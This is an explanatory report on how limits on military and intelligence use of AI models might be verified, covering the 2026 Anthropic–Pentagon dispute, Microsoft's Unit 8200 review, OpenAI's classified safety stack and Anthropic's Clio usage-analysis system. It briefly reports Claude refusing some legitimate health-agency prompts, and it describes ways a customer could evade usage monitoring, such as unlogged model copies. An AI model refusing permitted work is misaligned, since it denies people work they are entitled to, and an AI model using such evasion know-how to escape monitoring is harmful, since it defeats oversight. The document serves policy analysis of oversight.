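# Verifying limits on AI use in classified work through usage monitoring

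## What has to be verified, and why can the supplier not just read the logs?

Usage monitoring means automatically recording how people use a piece of software and sending some of that record, the usage telemetry, to someone other than the user. Companies that sell access to large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks) do this partly to enforce their use restrictions, the terms in a contract or policy that forbid certain uses of a model. This is fairly simple with ordinary customers, because the supplier, the company that provides the model, usually controls the service that the customer's text passes through and can read that text.

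Armies and intelligence agencies now use the same models on classified networks, and there the supplier generally cannot look. Suppose a supplier has forbidden an agency to use its model for mass surveillance of the agency's own citizens, and the agency has promised to comply. A verifier, who might be the supplier, a neutral auditor or a public oversight body, would like to know whether the agency keeps the promise. The agency has good reasons not to show the verifier what it is doing. In the United States this stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, fell out with the Department of War over two restrictions of this kind. (The department went by the name Department of Defense until September 2025; most people call it the Pentagon.)

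### Requests, logs and classified networks

A user sends a model a request, which is a block of text containing the question, some standing instructions, any attached files and usually the conversation so far. The model returns a reply, which may include a tool call, an instruction for the surrounding software to do something such as run a search or query a database. The software then sends the result back to the model in another request. An analyst who types one sentence to an AI agent may set off hundreds of requests without seeing any of them.

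The server that handles requests can log each one, and whoever runs the server decides what to record. Nearly every log holds metadata: the time, the account, the model version, the length of the text in each direction, and whether anything failed. Some logs also hold the content, meaning the text itself, the files and the tool calls. If an analyst pastes in forty intercepted messages and asks who the senders are, the metadata might show that account 4471 sent a long text at 14:02 and got a short one back. The metadata could look exactly the same whether the messages came from Americans or foreign soldiers. The content is therefore the part of the log most relevant to a ban on domestic surveillance, but it also contains the secrets.

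The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do to national security. A person who wants to read it must have a clearance, which the government grants after an investigation, and a need to know, which means that whoever holds the information has judged that the person requires that particular item for official work. A log of Secret conversations is itself Secret, so clearing the supplier's staff removes only one obstacle to reading it. Anthropic, for example, had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting but could not view the Pentagon's prompts, as Judge Rita Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

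The supplier also faces a physical obstacle to reading the logs. A classified cloud is a set of data centres that a commercial cloud company runs for government work at a given level of secrecy, with cleared staff. An air-gapped network is one with no connection to outside networks. The terms overlap, because a classified cloud normally has no link to the public internet either. In a classified cloud, a company other than the customer has people near the hardware, and they could in principle keep or check a record. On an air-gapped network that the customer runs for itself, in a headquarters or aboard a ship, there may be nobody but the customer. The customer's security officers decide what leaves such a network, including any compliance report.

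Suppliers also often provide their models through another company. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified systems through Palantir, a defence software company, so the user, the platform operator and the supplier were three different organisations. Even a supplier allowed to read the whole log would be relying on a record that someone else kept.

### The dispute of 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, under a looser policy than the commercial one. The policy permitted, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that, to the company's knowledge, the Pentagon raised no objection to these limits when it began using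 the models.

That changed in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" (officials also say "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put similar language in all its contracts for AI services.

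The two that remained were Anthropic's red lines, restrictions that a supplier treats as not negotiable. Anthropic's chief executive explained them publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). By fully autonomous weapons he meant weapons that choose and attack their targets with no person involved at any stage, and he argued that current models were too unreliable for this. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can automatically assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, for very large numbers of people. By his account, then, some of what Anthropic wanted to forbid was legal. An agency could fully comply with an "all lawful uses" clause and still cross the red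 line, and an auditor who checked only for legality would pass the agency.

Two days before that statement, Hegseth had met Amodei and given him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from certain procurements, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Late that night, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* reported that the agreement included similar-sounding prohibitions but tied them to existing law and Pentagon policy.

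Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, wrote in the memorandum behind the designation that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He was referring to a remark that an Anthropic executive had allegedly made to a software vendor, which press reports connected with the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic has denied that an executive raised concerns, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Whatever the executive said, the department treated a supplier's question about a particular mission as evidence of a security risk. It would probably resist a monitoring scheme that depends on suppliers asking such questions.

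The department made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results so far. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under that law and the wider ban on dealings with contractors. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied the statute to a company it did not cover.

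Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the opinion, quotes the majority as holding that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had never meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority also excused Hegseth from looking for a milder remedy, because doing so would have required "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by the department's main contractors. If the judges were right that this inquiry would have been slow and uncertain, the Pentagon probably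 had no ready inventory of those uses to give an outside verifier.

The designation under the 2018 law thus still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, was still predicting on 20 November that the court would probably agree. In the California case, the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal against an earlier, preliminary injunction as open in October.

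Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved to other suppliers. In February, Claude was the only leading model on its classified systems, and a competitor, reportedly xAI, had already accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, Michael said about 90% of classified work had left Anthropic, and users of Palantir's Maven system were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

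Neither side in the litigation disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A supplier's restriction binds the Pentagon only if the Pentagon signs a contract that includes it. Any monitoring that goes with the restriction also needs the Pentagon's signature, unless a legislature requires the monitoring.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Much of the quarrel was about who gets to stop a military operation, which is a separate question from who gets to know about it. Monitoring establishes what happened, verification establishes whether a report of what happened is true, and enforcement stops a use or attaches a consequence to it. A household electricity meter monitors usage, the tamper-proof seal on the meter helps with verification, and the company's power to cut off the supply is enforcement. Anthropic's commercial service combines monitoring with enforcement, since its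 safeguards can detect a harmful request as it arrives and sometimes intervene. This may be one reason people confuse the two.

The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations is about enforcement, and a quarterly report would not stop any operation. But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that officials called it unworkable to litigate individual uses with the company "before or after the fact". The objection to disputes after the fact counts against any report that would start an argument about a particular mission. It is less clear whether it counts against a report that mentions no missions.

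### Four demands on the report

Such a report would have to be true, complete and informative about the restriction, and reveal nothing about operations. To make these demands more exact, let U be everything the customer did with the model in some period, L the part of U recorded in the log, and f the agreed procedure that turns a log into a report r.

The report is true if r = f(L), meaning that the reported figure comes from applying the agreed procedure to the log. It is complete if L = U, meaning that the log covers all of the customer's use. A customer could produce a true but incomplete report by logging a million harmless requests, applying f to them correctly, and running its surveillance programme on a second copy of the model that keeps no log.

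The report is informative if f gives one result when U contains a forbidden use and another when it does not. Even an accurate count of requests per month fails this test. The report is silent if f gives the same or nearly the same result for any two sets of permitted uses, however different the operations behind them. The count also fails this test, because a jump in the week before a raid could tip off the target.

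In theory, a one-word report would satisfy the last two demands, with "yes" meaning that a forbidden use occurred and "no" that none did. In practice, a classifier, a program that assigns content to categories such as permitted or suspect, would make a large share of these decisions, and classifiers make mistakes. The verifier will therefore want to know what triggered a "yes" or, after a "no", what the classifier tends to miss. Both questions are hard to answer without revealing operational details.

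Completeness also conflicts with secrecy. A customer would most like to leave its most secret programmes out of a report, because even a unit's use of a language model may be classified there. But a report that omits them doesn't cover the programmes where a forbidden use would most likely occur.

### Two threats

How hard the four demands are to meet depends on whom the verifier is worried about. The first case is an intelligence analyst who uses the model to compile a file on a neighbour. The agency forbids this as firmly as the supplier does, and would discipline the analyst if it knew. It runs the servers, can lawfully read the content, and has no motive to falsify the log, but it needs a way to notice one bad conversation among millions. An outsider needs only some assurance that the agency is looking for such misuse, and can otherwise rely on the agency's records.

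If the agency itself has decided on the forbidden use, the organisation under suspicion also runs the machines, keeps the log, and decides what is classified and which inspectors have a need to know. It can switch off logging for one project, delete log entries afterwards or run another copy of the model elsewhere. The analysts who do the work are obeying orders, so no internal alarm will flag them. Better detection software does not help much, because the agency controls what data the software receives. The verifier needs evidence that the agency could not have forged, covering the uses it left out as well as those it reported.

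In intermediate cases, only part of the customer is hiding a use. A contractor may hide it from the Pentagon, or a small programme may hide it from its own headquarters, whose auditors lack access to the programme. The rest of the customer is then on the verifier's side, and verification depends on whether it can see enough to detect the use.

The second threat is serious even if the Pentagon is honest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the department agreed with his company's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. He may well be right, but a contract can outlast the officials who signed it, and their successors may disagree with the prohibition. A customer with several suppliers can also move the work to a model whose terms allow it, which is easier than deceiving the first supplier. The move breaks no promise to that supplier and leaves nothing in its telemetry. Monitoring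 one model could therefore show, at most, that the agency did not use that model for mass surveillance.

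## What have suppliers been able to see of military and intelligence use?

In the cases on public record, suppliers could rarely show much from their own data about how their products were used. What they saw depended largely on who ran the servers. Anthropic delivered a finished model and then saw nothing of how the Pentagon used it on classified networks. Microsoft owned the data centres where an Israeli intelligence unit kept its files, so it had the bills, the contracts and its own employees' emails, although it did not open the files. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon lets the company run its own safety software in a classified cloud. That could let it see more than Anthropic or Microsoft did, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence of what it sees.

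### Anthropic after delivery

Amazon and Palantir both helped bring Claude onto the Pentagon's classified systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Amazon built secure data centres for American intelligence agencies after a partnership began in 2013. In 2024, Palantir joined Amazon and Anthropic to offer Claude to military and spy agencies. Palantir's platform could hold data classified up to Secret. According to Scientific American, this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems.

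In its April 2026 brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic stated that once Claude is running in a classified Pentagon environment, the company has "no visibility into how it is used". Its staff cannot log in, change the running model or switch it off. They also cannot operate or read any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe is a small program that checks the numbers a model computes while processing text for signs of something, such as a harmful request.) The company can shape the model's behaviour only before delivering it, mainly through training. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then run their own tests, and the Pentagon decides whether to use the model.

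The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of being able to disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, so the company had good reason to stress how little it could see or change. The government had an equally good reason to prove the company wrong, but did not. Michael filed a declaration in the spring describing ways Anthropic might still affect its models after delivery. By August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had backed away from the idea of a back door, and nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked one. The court described the restrictions on the Pentagon's use as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

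According to the same ruling, Claude Gov has a limited safeguard that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block a request or change what the model does. The classified networks where Claude ran may therefore already hold data that could be used in a compliance report. It is unclear what the scores measure, how long they are kept and whether anyone at the Pentagon looks at them. Anthropic evidently managed to install a program that scores classified prompts, but there was no agreed way for the results to leave the network.

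Anthropic did know something about its customer's work from other sources. Amodei named intelligence analysis and modelling and simulation among the military uses of Claude in his February statement, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's account adds operational planning and cyberwarfare. A company could learn such broad categories from contracts and sales meetings. Anthropic also heard about problems. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Once Anthropic became aware of this, it worked with the government and other companies to fix it.

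Problems of this kind give a supplier a skewed picture of use. Customers will probably complain when the model refuses a legitimate request, but they have no reason to get in touch when it fulfills a forbidden one. This affects how much weight to give Anthropic's assurances. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case where the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. A company spokesperson told reporters that agencies were using Claude for intelligence work "in line with our Usage Policy", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Both statements may well be true, but Anthropic could not see the prompts, so the second must have rested on what the customer and its contractors told the company, or on a lack of evidence to the contrary.

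The company's own cleared engineers may not be able to tell it how its model is used. According to Anthropic, only the Pentagon can give them access to a deployed model, and they then work for the Pentagon and under its oversight. An engineer who noticed a forbidden use while doing that work would have learned a classified fact, and would generally have no right to tell colleagues who lacked the clearance or the need to know.

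### The Venezuela raid

A senior administration official told Axios that the military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Maduro. The official said an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied Anthropic might disapprove because people had been shot. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon and had talked to industry partners only about routine technical matters.

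According to the official, Anthropic asked another company whether the military had used its model in one of the most widely reported operations of the year. Anthropic denies asking. The company did not learn of the use from its own data in either account, and public accounts don't make clear what Claude did in the operation. By the time Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, he could have heard of the use from the Pentagon or the press.

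The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found little more in the government's own file, which does not record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. A supplier with even a crude count of uses by category would not have needed to ask a contractor. But it might also have asked more questions, which is presumably what the Pentagon feared.

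Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to the red lines. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cited a defence official's claim that in a conversation about shooting down a nuclear missile, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

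Whichever account is right, requiring officers to ask the supplier for exceptions would give it far more sensitive information than most forms of monitoring. An officer has to describe the operation to someone at the company before it happens, whereas a monthly figure computed from old logs discloses much less, and only later. A customer that cares about secrecy should therefore prefer a narrow restriction without exceptions to a broad one that requires calling the supplier for exceptions.

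### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft saw considerably more, because its customer, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's own commercial cloud, Azure. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, had been storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. Microsoft had given the unit a "customised and segregated area" within Azure, and the system captured millions of calls a day. According to leaked company documents, servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data and servers in Ireland held a smaller amount, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

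Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and confirmed that its standard terms prohibit this type of use. In May 2025 the company had reported that an earlier internal and external review found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says the May finding was favourable partly because "those who knew most told the least".

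For the second review Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September 2025 that the review had drawn on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The reviewers did not look at anything the Israeli defence ministry had stored. They found evidence in the company's records that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including figures on the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

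Knowing how much data a customer stores reveals little about what the data is. Digital telephone systems commonly carry speech at 64 kilobits a second, or about 29 megabytes an hour. At that rate, 11,500 terabytes would hold roughly 400 million hours of calls. The same space would hold about 5 million hours of video at 5 megabits a second, which a military with many drones might also want to keep. The figure is therefore consistent with the enormous archive of phone calls that the Guardian reported, but also with a large collection of video.

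The AI services a customer uses can help show what it is doing. According to an Associated Press investigation, the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. A customer that pays for a lot of storage, transcription and translation on the same account probably has recorded speech in a foreign language. The investigation also found that the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, as Fortune reported. Anyone with the consumption figures could have seen that the military had begun to rely heavily on these products, and roughly when.

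Staff emails and messages were probably the most revealing records. Microsoft engineers had to help design a segregated area, and they can hardly have done that without hearing something about its purpose. But these records contain only what employees chose to write down, and some of those employees may have had divided loyalties. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists there. The company's investigators examined whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the army. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, they also examined whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. The head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers have since left.

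This helps explain why Microsoft needed outsiders to prompt the search. Business records are much more useful for testing a specific allegation than for generating one. The storage figures must have been in Microsoft's billing systems all along, since it charges for storage. But a large bill from a defence ministry is not suspicious in itself, and the people who could have explained it apparently did not. Smith said that the Guardian had relied partly on sources outside Microsoft with information that "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those sources supplied an allegation specific enough to check, with a particular unit, a type of data, a country and a starting date.

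Microsoft's decision did not depend on proof of what the files contained. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, says the company gave the ministry a chance to provide further information showing that its use complied with the terms. In effect, the ministry had to account for the evidence or lose the service. A supplier that owns the servers can do this because it is free to stop serving a customer whose explanation it does not accept. Losing the service may do the customer little harm, however. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

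With the final review, which left the factual findings unchanged, Microsoft announced five changes. It will examine national-security contracts more closely before signing them, review its oversight of employees with security clearances abroad, revisit its policies when circumstances change, give staff more guidance, and offer them a new channel for raising concerns, anonymously if they wish. None of these involves collecting more data about what customers do. The company seems to have concluded that its main weakness was that its own people did not report what they knew. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, describe the change on clearances as covering employees with clearances from foreign governments. This change addresses the weakness directly, because such employees may be legally bound to keep a customer's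 secrets from their own employer.

The summary also mentions an arrangement under which Microsoft saw individual requests. In the weeks after the October 2023 attack, Microsoft gave the Israeli government limited emergency support to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. This resembles the approval role that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking. The Israeli government accepted this role briefly and for a narrow purpose because it wanted support beyond its ordinary contract.

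### What a commercial usage record contains

Microsoft's investigators worked mainly with records about storage and about people. A company that sells access to a language model keeps more detailed records of use because it charges by the token, a fragment of a word that averages about four characters in English. A typical commercial service records the following for each request, or as hourly or daily totals, whether or not it keeps the text.

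| Field | What it records | What it could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Account, project or key | Which customer, team or program sent the request | Which office uses the model, and whether an excluded one does |
| Time | When the request arrived | Human working hours, a machine running day and night, or a surge before an event |
| Tokens in and out | The length of the request and of the reply | Sorting or summarising (long in, short out) or drafting (short in, long out) |
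| Cached tokens | How much of the request repeated the opening of an earlier one | One set of instructions applied to many different items |
| Model and service | Which model, and any add-on such as transcription or web search | The kind of material, such as speech or images |
| Region | Where the data centre is | Which country's law applies, and roughly where the work takes place |
| Batch or live | Whether the customer accepted a delay for a lower price | Bulk processing of stored records |
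| Outcome | A finished reply, a tool call, an error or a refusal | An AI agent at work, or repeated attempts at something the model declines to do |

The billing record has a field for cached tokens because the service charges less for them. When thousands of requests begin with the same instructions, the service can save computation by keeping its processed form of that opening and reusing it. This cache is derived from the customer's content, and services usually delete it after minutes or hours. The billing record keeps only the number of cached tokens.

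Several fields together can reveal a good deal about how a customer works. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort a million messages a day, each about 100 tokens long, with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions each time and a one-word answer. The record would show a million requests a day, nearly all with 2,000 cached tokens, about 100 new ones and one or two in reply. A reader would conclude that a machine was sorting short texts by fixed rules, but could not tell whether the texts were Americans' private messages or requests for spare parts.

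The record that reaches the supplier may also be much less detailed. If the customer uses the model through a platform such as Palantir's, the account field may name only the platform, so an entire army would look like one user. If the model runs in a classified cloud, the supplier would receive only what the customer agreed to release. A supplier that charges by volume would still need at least the total usage for its invoices. That total is a plausible starting point for negotiations because the customer would be disclosing it anyway.

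### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon would let the company see more than billing information. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published on 28 February 2026, describes a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", meaning the filters and monitoring programs around a model, and retains full discretion over it. The company does not supply models without safety training. It also does not install models on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as those aboard a drone, though people dispute whether this keeps the models out of autonomous weapons. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed, including running and updating classifiers".

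OpenAI contrasts its approach with that of other laboratories, which it says have relied mainly on usage policies in national-security work. This matches the California court's findings about Anthropic. But a company can supply a classifier without seeing its results. Claude Gov also came with a program that scored prompts, and Anthropic could not read the scores. OpenAI's mention of "updating" is therefore more significant, because improving a classifier normally requires someone to look at cases it got wrong, and on a classified network that means reading classified requests. If OpenAI's cleared researchers do this, the company has a kind of access that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI did not explain in the post whether they read requests or only summaries, who operates the cloud, what happens after an alert, or what the researchers may tell colleagues without clearances.

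The change in who runs the software matters in itself. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that fifteen already rely on technology in production at a major commercial provider. He distinguishes the developer, which trains a model, from the deployer, which serves it, and the user, who sends requests. He found none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state acting as the deployer. Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon and its contractors were the deployer. Under OpenAI's design, the company serves the model and the Pentagon is only a user. This is an improvement, but Ansari found that the mechanisms work only against users of low to medium capability, and the Pentagon is more capable than that.

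Verification also depends on which text OpenAI checks use against. The company says it has red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the original wording on surveillance ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information under existing law. On 2 March the company announced additional language that forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. This covers deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought, which had been one of Amodei's main worries. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make compliance depend partly on the user's intent, which is hard to judge from logs.

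The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This commitment is much easier to check. If OpenAI can see which organisations hold accounts, it could check using the account field alone, without reading any requests. The check would miss an office that runs requests for an intelligence agency and passes on the answers.

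Critics mostly attacked the contract's legal standard. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) collects several of their objections. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, remarked that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had come with a legal memo declaring it compliant. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a concern more relevant to monitoring. She thought the original wording let the Pentagon use the model lawfully "without OpenAI leadership's knowledge", so the leaders could reassure their employees without lying. Her worry makes sense only if the safety stack can miss such a use, or if the people who notice it cannot tell the leadership. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.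 He headed a rival company that had lost the business that day, which is a reason to give his view somewhat less weight.

Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships, replied that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. She said the Pentagon was happy to let OpenAI build the model and refuse requests as it liked, so long as the company did not try to govern operations through usage policies. This would explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safety stack after rejecting two sentences from another company.

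It fits less well with documents that the Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". According to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026), OpenAI answered that the phrase did not appear in the final signed version of the $200 million contract. The military's preference is understandable, since refusals can get in the way of legitimate work, as the health agency's trouble with Claude shows. But refusals also help a monitor, because they mark requests that the model or a filter took to be forbidden. If the model rarely refuses, the classifiers have to find such requests without that help.

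By early December 2026, nine months after the agreement, OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of the safety stack in operation. There seem to be no figures on how many requests the classifiers examined or flagged, no error rates and no outside audit. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a Pentagon veteran had taken charge of the company's limits on military use. The appointment shows that someone is responsible for the policy, but it gives outsiders no way to check the results. Much of the evidence would be classified, so the lack of published results does not mean that the system has failed. Still, "independently verify" describes, at best, something OpenAI can do for itself, while everyone else has to rely on what the company and the Pentagon say.

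### Google and the other suppliers

Even less is public about what the remaining suppliers can see. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with six companies after its break with Anthropic. Google was among those that agreed to classified use, despite objections from employees who warned that the military might use the company's software "in inhumane or extremely harmful ways".

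A Google spokesperson responded that the company was committed to a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This resembles OpenAI's first two red lines. But OpenAI also described how it expects to learn of a violation, whereas Google's statement covers only how AI should be used. A verifier could not tell from it whether Google receives risk scores, monthly billing data or nothing from the Pentagon's classified networks.

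## How can software report on conversations that nobody outside may read?

A billing record shows how much a customer uses a model but little about what they use it for. The conversations would show this, but a military customer will not hand them over. Software could instead read the conversations on the customer's own servers and release only counts and short descriptions. AI companies already run such software on their consumer chatbots, because they have promised users some privacy and because no staff could read millions of messages a day. No company appears to have published such results from a classified network, where this kind of reporting is still a proposal.

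### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described its steps and printed most of its prompts.

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small, cheap model reads each one and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user is asking for. The answers are called facets. The model is instructed to use at most two sentences for each and to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and places. Ordinary code computes other facets, such as the number of messages.

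Next, a program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into k groups, where k can be many thousands. It places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity Clio would miss.

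Clio then drops every group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads 50 of the answers, plus 50 from just outside the group for contrast, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description. Another model rates the description for privacy from 1 (it could identify a person or a handful of people) to 5 (it contains nothing identifying), and Clio removes any group that scores below 3. At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

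One example comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. A user wanted a caption for a video about why local small businesses should use video marketing. The facet mentioned a caption about digital marketing for small businesses, but the conversation ended up in a group titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which does not mention businesses. Similarly, if an analyst pasted in forty intercepted messages, the conversation might end up in a group about identifying who wrote short texts. The title would not show whether the writers were Americans unless someone had added a question about that.

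Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they had chosen. Clio placed 94% of them under the right one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second invented set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. They attributed this partly to the test, since Claude tended to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations and some of the topics overlapped. A verifier looking for forbidden uses should probably assume the lower figure.

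To test privacy, the researchers ran an automated rater over 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first model summarised them, and none of the final group descriptions had a privacy rating of 3 or below. The rater had scored 98% on 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details.

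### Outside researchers and Anthropic's data

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design studies with it: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers and gave the researchers only descriptions and counts. A verifier could have a similar arrangement with a classified network, except that the customer would hold the data and the supplier might be the outsider.

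In the pilot, Anthropic also found that badly worded questions put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. A supplier that tested its questions on unclassified text would have the same problem, probably a worse one, because intelligence work resembles public chat even less than Claude conversations do.

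Anthropic's staff also reviewed every group description before release. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including some that described how users had got around safeguards. They told the researchers why in each case. A military customer would presumably insist on a similar review, and it might most want to remove the descriptions that revealed a forbidden use.

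According to the appendix, the size of a group is also an unreliable measure of how common a topic is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups and one topic may be split across several of them. Descriptions tend to exaggerate harm, partly because the model is prompted to describe harmful behaviour in specific terms. A model told to report what went wrong in each conversation will find something wrong in every one. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

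### Fixed labels in the ChatGPT study

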